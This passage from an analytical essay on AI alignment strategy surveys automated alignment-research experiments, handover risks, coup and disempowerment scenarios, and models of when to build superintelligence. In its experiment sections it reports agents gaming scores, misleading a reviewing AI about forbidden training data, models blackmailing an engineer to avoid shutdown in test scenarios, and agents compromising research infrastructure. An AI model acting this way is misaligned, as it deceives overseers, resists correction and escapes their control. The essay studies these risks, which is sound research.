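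Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose scheming is 50% likely before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless and leave the probability at 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, fifty times as high as if the papers were independent. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

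Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make such mistakes too. They give plausible reasons why AI's mistakes should be harder to find, but they don't measure how much harder. They propose an experiment that would help, in which people without expertise judge research with the help of AI and experts then grade their judgments.

The assumption that people can evaluate the helpers' work probably matters most, because evaluation can partly make up for dishonest helpers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the helpers are honest and, independently, a 60% chance that people can evaluate their work. If either were enough, the plan would have a 92% chance of passing this stage. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, honest helpers whom nobody can check will still make undetected errors, and the chance is closer to 60%. OpenAI said in 2023 that solving alignment would include convincing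 the machine learning and safety community that it had done so, which is a useful requirement only if that community is hard to convince of something false.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

Anthropic has published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research with little human help. Both used problems with a numerical score, so they test the plan where evaluation is easiest.

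In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as humans would have to do with superintelligence. A small model labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learned from them. Scores ranged from 0, if the larger model was no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

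The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the best. Their methods' results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

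The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the agents' best. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the agents' work than the summary suggests, but it provides no evidence that their work helps with a production model.

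The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was right. Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify these entries because it knew what an honest solution should look like, which it often wouldn't know with conceptual research.

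The second experiment covered ten familiar failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden.

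On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also did better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

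Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on side effects was also fairly loose. A method could lower a model's score for following instructions by about 11 points before the check reliably rejected it. The winning methods lowered that score on all ten failures, and on five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, enough to make a company hesitate to ship the model.

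Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent retrained the same model and hoped for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals, for example by planning to describe forbidden training data as a "generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that another AI system detected, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

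Together, the experiments show that AI can already speed up alignment research when people can supply a good way to score the results. People still had to choose the failures, build the benchmarks and decide what counted as cheating, and if they had done this badly, the agents would have optimized the wrong thing.

### Whether methods carry over to stronger systems

Chen and colleagues also tried one step of the chain. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

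That is an impressive result for so little data, but the handover was easy. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the helper was almost as capable as the model it was aligning. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing its score on the audit itself. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers now do a great deal of this training.

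Other research shows why a score on the training target can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) studied models that misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. As the research digest *AI safety at the frontier* explains, training on similar scenarios suppressed the behavior on the test without reducing misalignment in separate audits. This made the test less useful as a warning. Chen and colleagues likewise found that their agents' methods did not generalize when the agents optimized only one benchmark.

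Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that was less like the test. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' misbehavior in the test's fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI behaving well also helped.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI at an intermediate stage, before training it to reason. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference. These are early results from one model, and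 the two companies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. But later training can erase the effect of such documents, which should worry anyone who hopes to use them to align a much stronger system.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment and describes one way a model's alignment can fail to last. If developers take a model that thinks in generally aligned ways and train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

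All this evidence comes from systems that people can still mostly understand. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The essay *Returning to ARC* warns that methods for preventing malicious behavior will probably break down once people can't recognize such behavior even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The essay also suggests that many methods may fail together, in which case earlier successful handovers might provide very little evidence that the next one will succeed.

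### Whether there is enough time

Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research. So there should be some period before a loss of control when somebody has capable helpers, though it might be short.

Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, doubts that there will be a clear gap, because AI's abilities are uneven and many companies deploy it at once in many industries. Barak expects AI to be in wide use, including where it could do great harm, before a superhuman safety researcher exists. Events at OpenAI fit this view. In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, at least a year and a half before it expects to have an automated researcher. The incident shows that AI can become hard to contain before it can do a researcher's whole job. It was far from a catastrophe, though,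 so it doesn't show that the helpers will come too late to prevent one.

Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will make AI safe. As in computer security, safety will need many layers of defense, and people take a long time to install them. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. An automated researcher could find a better method in an afternoon, but that wouldn't shorten such delays much. Layers of defense also help less if they all fail at the same point, a concern *Returning to ARC* raises.

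Even if a gap exists, faster research might not make it long enough, because the same AI can speed up the work that makes AI dangerous. Suppose that with only human researchers, alignment would take ten years and the first dangerous systems would arrive in five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes a year and the dangerous systems arrive in six months. Alignment is still too late, and there is less time for anyone else to react. For the plan to work in this example, AI has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up the work that makes AI dangerous.

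Progress on alignment could instead fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks gave quick results. But they expect that some of the more serious failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs.

Companies can influence the ratio through how they allocate their compute. Barak proposes that they always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of it to safety, instead of waiting until they have an AI scientist and then using that scientist on safety first. Restricting dangerous research does not by itself move compute to safety. When OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026, the compute it allocated to their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but similar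 work on other models grew enough to replace about 85% of that loss.

A company can also slow down. In the example above, a six-month pause in capabilities research would be enough, provided alignment research continued at full speed and no rival used the time to build the dangerous system first. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But a company that fears its rivals may not slow down alone, which is why Plan A calls for an international agreement to give this research more time.

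## Suppose alignment is solved: who holds power afterwards

Suppose the research described in the previous section succeeds, and a company has a superintelligence that does what the company intends. Some people expect the superintelligence to handle the remaining problems. Others expect it to make its owners dictators. They disagree partly about politics, but they also mean different things by "solved".

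### What "solved" can mean

Carlsmith uses "loss of control" to mean that AIs seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. People have solved alignment if they have avoided that outcome so far, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do the main useful things they are capable of. This definition requires only that somebody could put the agents to good use, so a totalitarian government that used them mostly for bad purposes could still have solved alignment.

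Carlsmith contrasts this definition with several stricter standards. For each standard, the last column of the table lists problems that could remain even if people met it.

| Standard | What it requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's definition | No loss of control so far, and safe access to the main benefits | A rival's AI escapes control soon afterwards |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for the first few decades | Loss of control later |
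| Safety at all scales | Developers can safely build even the most powerful AI possible | Careless rivals move faster |
| Fully competitive safety | Careful developers can keep up with extremely careless ones | People use obedient AI to seize power |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever | A permanent dictatorship of humans |
| Complete alignment | AI shares the values "we" would hold after unlimited reflection | "We" leaves some people out |

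These standards support different conclusions. Under Carlsmith's own standard, one developer has superintelligent help, but a careless rival may be about to build something dangerous, so a treaty restraining that rival would still be valuable. The case for the treaty is weaker under fully competitive safety, because careful developers can keep up without compromising on safety. But even if every standard except the last were met, we would have no reason to expect more than a handful of people to decide what AI does.

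The standards also leave open whether an aligned AI is obedient or good. In the comments on *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one participant distinguishes a superintelligence that does what people want from one that works out what is ethical and acts on it, and says that almost nobody is working on the ethical kind. The obedient kind would help its operator rig an election, while the ethical kind would refuse. But an AI that acts on its own view of ethics might also refuse to let anyone correct that view, which would be a disaster if the view were subtly wrong.

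If the AI is obedient, it matters whom it obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call whoever the AI is aligned with the alignment target. The target could be a company's executives, its users, or every being whose interests matter morally. They distinguish static alignment, in which the AI's goals match the target's goals today, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals keep matching as the target's goals change. An aspiring dictator with a long and changing plan needs dynamic alignment, because a statically aligned AI might stop cooperating halfway through. But it might also stop serving people with better intentions when their goals change.

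Supposing alignment solved is also useless if alignment is defined too broadly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes alone. If every harm that AI contributes to counts as misalignment, aligned AI is harmless by definition, and anyone who supposes alignment solved has assumed away the harms they wanted to study. Most arguments about power therefore assume only that AI reliably does what the people or institutions in charge of it intend.

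### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

People who want to seize power have usually needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse or talk. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the plot has a 37% chance of staying secret. If obedient AI replaces 95 of them, the chance rises to 95%.

*AI-enabled coups* describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the head of state personally. A chief executive could build a secret loyalty into a company's models, in a sense aligning them successfully but to the wrong person, and governments and armies would then deploy the models without knowing about it. Or a few people at the leading AI project could keep its best system to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else had something much weaker. Alignment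 makes each of these plans more dangerous, because a plotter has to be able to rely on the AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for companies and governments. Companies would train their models to refuse to help with coups, have auditors search the models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would forbid official AI systems from serving one person's or party's interests, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

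Some of these safeguards require models that refuse to help with a coup, which is a different kind of alignment from the simple obedience that creates the danger. The safeguards also have to be in place early, because a president who already commands a loyal automated army has little reason to accept a rule against having one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine whether better alignment generally makes misuse more likely. They describe a possible dilemma in which misaligned AI might disempower humanity, while aligned AI might give its operators the power to do so. Some philosophers think the dilemma follows from what "aligned" means, since a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because if the alignment target included every being with moral interests, there would be nobody whose interests the AI could ignore. Alignment also comes in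 degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans.

The tradeoff is harder to avoid in practice, because most methods for aligning a model work for almost any goal. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train it to give answers that people prefer. Someone with different preferences can use the same method, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safety training. Developers can also directly adjust a model's internal representations to make it either more honest or less honest. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method for training a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles, acknowledges that the method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

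Safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. But whoever controls a corrigible AI can also give it worse goals. A highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would be much harder to abuse, but people may not want to buy an assistant that resists instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about research that makes a model's behavior stable under unusual or hostile inputs, because such research doesn't directly give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. However, a stable model with badly chosen goals would be harder to fix.

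Alignment research can increase the risk of misuse and still do more good than harm. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose the research reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 40% to 10% and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 20%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both rises from 57% to 72%. In this example, the research would do net harm only if it raised the misuse risk above about 37%.

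### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human work and thought in these systems, the systems have less need to serve people. This can happen without the AIs conspiring or wanting power.

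In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. Educated citizens with political power made economies more productive and armies stronger. If AI can both produce and fight, a government can neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. Losses in different areas may reinforce one another. People who no longer earn wages depend more on the state and have less to threaten it with if it ignores them.

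Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply in the form of rough notes, identifies a weak point in the argument. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Governments can tax whatever AIs earn. People with money will also decide which culture sells, even if AI produces nearly all of it. Davidson concedes that this wouldn't protect everyone. A small number of owners, executives and officials might end up with nearly all the power, which would be an important danger even without a coup.

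Davidson doubts that the people who control the leading states and AI companies, only a few dozen in all, would lose power along with everyone else. If alignment is solved, superintelligent advisers can truthfully warn them that they are about to lose control, and they have a strong incentive to coordinate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

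Defenders of the argument reply that the people at the top of an institution often serve it more than they control it. They add that if a government's AI obeys the president personally, the president can become a dictator. The obvious safeguard against such a coup is to make the AI loyal to the institution and its rules instead, but then officials may gradually end up just signing what the AI has prepared.

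The British monarchy is a favorite example, and it supports the claim that formal power can become empty. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example doesn't show that rulers give up power without noticing, since Charles I fought a civil war over royal power and was executed.

Davidson also suggests leaving much of this problem until later, because if the loss is gradual, people will have time to understand it and AI to help them respond. How much time they would have depends on growth rates. Suppose that organizations no human really directs own 1% of all wealth. If their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 20%, they will own half of everything after about 57 years. If their wealth doubles every year while human wealth still grows by 20%, they will own half after nine. In the slower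 case, people would have plenty of warning but not much reason to act on it, since by the end they would be more than 30,000 times as rich as when they started.

Davidson then tries to improve the argument. In the new version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and people choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful AI is available, but most people don't want it and dismiss warnings from those who use it. This is easier to believe than a story in which every leader makes the same mistake. However, these AIs are at least mildly misaligned, so alignment is no longer solved in this version.

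The dispute therefore depends heavily on what alignment guarantees. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asked whether people who worry about this outcome think that most people won't get an AI that faithfully represents them, or that people would lose power even if everyone had one. In the first case, laws guaranteeing access could help a great deal. The second requires something in the competition between institutions that makes even well-advised people lose power, and nobody has yet described a convincing example in enough detail to settle the matter.

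### Aligned systems that combine badly

Großmann argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one experiment cited in support, Shen and colleagues built organizations out of AI agents whose models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organizations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. In another, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents that shared a cooperative goal sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals once they could talk privately.

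These experiments give the claim only limited support. As Großmann acknowledges, the studies define alignment in different ways, and none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The agents may have had flaws that showed up only in groups. In that case, aligning each agent better might fix the problem, the solution Großmann rejects.

A simple example from game theory makes a better case. Two countries each have a superintelligence that perfectly serves its own government. Each government can restrain its military AI program or race ahead, with these payoffs:

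| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A restrains | 3 for each | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| Country A races | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If they choose once and can't make a binding agreement, both race and get 1, although each could have had 3 if neither had raced. Both AIs have worked as intended, but for different sides, so aligning each more closely with its own side would not help.

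Davidson expects leaders to escape this trap because they face it repeatedly. If each country holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the next round matters at least a third as much as the current one. AI might also help the two sides negotiate. But the argument from repetition fails if a country that races ahead once can disarm its rival for good, because the rival then can't retaliate.

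The trap disappears if both systems pursue the same goal, such as the good of everyone in both countries. Whether separately aligned systems are also aligned as a group therefore depends partly on what each is aligned to. If every government and company has its own obedient AI, their conflicts remain and each party becomes more capable.

AI systems can also do harm together without any conflict between them. Großmann gives the example of a public agency that invites comments on a proposed rule. Comments used to take time to write, which kept their number manageable. If AI can write them in almost no time, thousands of people can each make a reasonable request of an aligned assistant and together overwhelm the agency. Making each assistant more obedient would not prevent this, but the agency can probably fix it by changing its procedures.

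### Whether superintelligence would solve the rest

One reader replied to Dickens that all this effort is unnecessary, because an autonomous superintelligence with adequate values will probably solve the other problems, and nothing else people do will matter if they can't give it those values. This follows fairly naturally if "aligned" means good. A wise, well-meaning superintelligence with the power to act on its conclusions would presumably prevent coups and help governments avoid destructive races.

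If "aligned" means obedient, a good outcome also depends on what people ask the superintelligence to do. Optimists say people will ask it to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then to do that. But its owners might prefer to get what they want now. Dickens points out that solving an ethical problem is different from acting on the solution. Moral philosophers nearly all agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues, and an AI that obeyed today's consumers might make it cheaper.

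Carlsmith puts more weight on the help that an aligned superintelligence could give during the transition to advanced AI. It could help design safer successors, or report that it can't find a safe way to build them. It could also help rivals negotiate and advise people on difficult ethical decisions. The prospect of such help seems a good reason not to try to settle every question about the distant future now. But this argument leaves open who would get the advice and whether they would follow it.

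William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that people can't leave every problem to later AI. They expect AI to produce perhaps a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions. Some of these will come before superintelligent help is available. Others concern arrangements that may become fixed early, such as who controls the most powerful systems or who may claim resources in space. Someone has to decide whom an obedient superintelligence should obey before it can take instructions, so that decision can't be left to it.

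This answer supports early work on only some problems. If a decision can wait and an aligned AI would give better advice, it makes sense to wait. A question about the welfare of digital minds might wait if nobody has created such minds yet, but a rule about who commands an automated army probably can't.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* accepts that these problems are urgent but expects direct research to fail if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Philosophers have made little progress on some comparable questions in 300 years. Researchers also usually work on one problem at a time, but a mistake on any one problem might ruin the future. Dickens's incomplete list has eight problems. If each has an independent 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all eight is 0.4%. Raising one problem's chance to 90% increases the chance of solving all eight to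 only 0.7%, while raising every problem's chance to 60% increases it to 1.7%.

The example makes the worst-case assumption that the problems are independent and any failure is fatal, but it explains why Dickens prefers approaches that could help with all the problems at once. One is more research into which approach to take, but this soon has diminishing returns. Another is to build human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and stop before superintelligence. That still requires a pause, and AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Developers could also try to build a superintelligence that does philosophy well and acts on its conclusions, but they don't know how to judge philosophical work well enough to train it.

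Dickens favors a pause, but with considerable doubt. Companies at least work on alignment, but most ignore these other problems, which makes a pause more valuable. But most people care little about the welfare of AIs or wild animals, so humanity might waste the extra time, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans would.

Dickens's pessimism about direct research is more convincing for moral philosophy than for the distribution of power. We may never agree on how to compare the welfare of humans and digital minds, but we don't need a breakthrough in ethics to require two signatures before anyone retrains a military AI. A reader similarly objected that many of the listed problems are matters of governance and look perfectly solvable. Such rules would still be difficult to pass and enforce, but people can tell whether they are making progress.

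### When the advice reverses

If alignment is solved, people who worry about coups have good reason to want several independent developers, since each can resist another's attempt to seize power. But doubt that alignment will be solved is a reason to want fewer, because each additional developer is another chance for a fatal mistake, and competition gives all of them less time to be careful.

A simple model shows how the advice changes. Suppose that with one developer, the risk that its owners seize power is 30%, and that this risk is divided by the number of developers, so it is 15% with two and 3% with ten. Each developer also has some independent chance of building an AI that takes over. The table shows the chance of avoiding both outcomes.

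| Takeover risk from each developer | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (alignment solved) | 70% | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| 2% | 69% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| 10% | 63% | 69% | 56% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 54% | 31% | 10% |

With alignment solved, ten developers are the safest of these options. If each developer has a 2% chance of disaster, five are safest, and at 20%, one developer is slightly safer than two. So two people who agree completely about the danger of coups could still give opposite advice because they disagree about alignment.

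The model treats the developers' failures as independent. If they all use the same methods, they may succeed or fail together, and adding another developer would reduce safety less than the table suggests. But the model also leaves out racing. If more competitors make each developer less careful, adding one would reduce safety more than the table suggests.

The risk in the first column could also come from misuse rather than misalignment, if someone uses an obedient AI to start a pandemic that nobody else can stop. The table would look the same, and spreading control widely would be dangerous even with alignment solved. Adding more holders of power makes the world safer only if the others can contain the harm that any one of them does. They may be able to contain a coup, but containing a biological weapon is much harder.

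Slowing down can matter more than the number of developers. If two developers each took enough time to reduce their takeover risk from 10% to 2%, the chance of avoiding both outcomes would rise from 69% to 82%. Changing the number of developers wouldn't help at a 10% risk, because no other number in the table does better than two. A slowdown achieves less if alignment is already solved, because there is less takeover risk to reduce, but it could still leave time to set up safeguards against coups.

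Some measures are useful whatever one believes about alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list several that plausibly reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, including less intense races, outside assessments before companies deploy powerful systems, and clear liability for harm. Safeguards against coups may also reduce both risks, since a misaligned AI that carried out a coup could keep the power for itself.

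Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is more difficult to judge. Anyone can then run the model, which makes it harder for one company to monopolize AI and helps independent safety researchers. But people can also remove the model's safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone who is confident about alignment and mainly fears dictatorship might reasonably favor release, while someone who fears rogue AI or homemade weapons might oppose it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect is uncertain.

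Control can also be shared when there is only one developer. A single project could require the consent of a legislature, a court and several foreign governments before anyone changed its AI's goals or used the AI for military purposes. *AI-enabled coups* recommends avoiding a centralized project unless other risks make it necessary, and designing any such project so that its leaders can't use it to seize power. Sharing control in this way could combine much of the caution of having one developer with some of the protection of having many. However, the outside bodies would need their own experts and a way to stop the project that its leaders couldn't disable. Otherwise, their consent could become a formality.

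## When to build superintelligence: supposing the benefits and the rate of safety progress

A slowdown gives people time to make AI safer, but it also postpones whatever good an aligned superintelligence would do. If that good includes cures for most diseases, the AI could have saved people who will die during the delay. Two papers model this tradeoff. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth (a journal version followed in 2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people now alive should want superintelligence. Jones and Bostrom state most of their assumptions, and changing one often reverses the advice.

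### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones imagines that society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society should keep running the AI until

v(c) = g/δ,

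where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises, until they have too much to lose.

How fast v rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10:

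| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. Since v is already higher, at 6, society should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, so the useful result is how much the decision depends on them.

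A richer version of the model has a single decision, whether to adopt AI. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting, first if AI only speeds up growth and then if it also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
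|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even an immediate jump to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives matter much more, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Someone with this curvature who puts the risk at 20% should reject an AI that only makes people rich, but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy.

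In the simple model, the economy grows only while the AI is running, and waiting cannot make the AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends the paper, relaxes both assumptions. Allowing 2% growth without AI reduced the best running time from 37 to 15 years in one case and to zero in another. Houlden also considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the delay lost more value than the added safety gained, but in the most favorable case the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%. Houlden later found that, because of a coding error, the analysis had missed some cases in which a pause of the right length is worthwhile.

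### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true whenever x is below 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the usual comparison to Russian roulette.

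But 97% is the break-even probability only if the alternative is never to launch. A patient can also wait for surgery to become safer. As an illustration, suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, that 1% of people die each year from other causes, and that safety work reduces the AI risk by a fraction k each year. Suppose also that people care only about living to see a successful launch. Waiting costs them 1% of that chance each year. It also reduces the AI risk by k × 0.2, which has to be compared with today's 80% chance of success. Waiting therefore pays at first if

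k × 0.2/0.8 > 0.01,

or k is above 4%. If k is 10% a year, they should wait, and if it is 2%, they should build now. At 10%, the gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and they should launch after about eight years, when the risk is about 9%. Their chance of living to see a successful launch is then 84%, up from 80%.

Bostrom's model works in much the same way, but it also counts the years people live before the launch, and it uses a mortality of 2.5% a year to match a life expectancy of 40 years. People should launch once the AI risk has fallen to

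(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are mortality before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The best waits include the following:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
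| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety progresses very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves little. The longest waits come in between, when the initial risk is high. (One entry in the paper seems to be a mistake. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

A 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is a close case, so other assumptions easily change the answer. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

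Bostrom also doubts that safety would progress steadily, because researchers could learn much more once they had the finished system to study. In one scenario, progress comes in a burst at that point. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the following year, and then much more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is exactly as long as the burst and roughly halves the risk. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that if people can also choose how quickly to reach a finished system, they should often hurry to that stage and then pause.

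The paper sets aside future generations, the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and other matters it calls "arcane". It also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, partly because a real pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing development into military or secret projects, or becoming permanent.

### Varying the benefits and the rate of progress

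The next table applies Bostrom's formula to a 20% risk and changes one assumption at a time. The changed values are only illustrations.

| Assumption changed | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | None |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 11 years | 4 years |
| Only a tenth of people get the longer lives | 3 years | None |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 7 years | None |
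| Ordinary medicine halves mortality first | 7 years | None |

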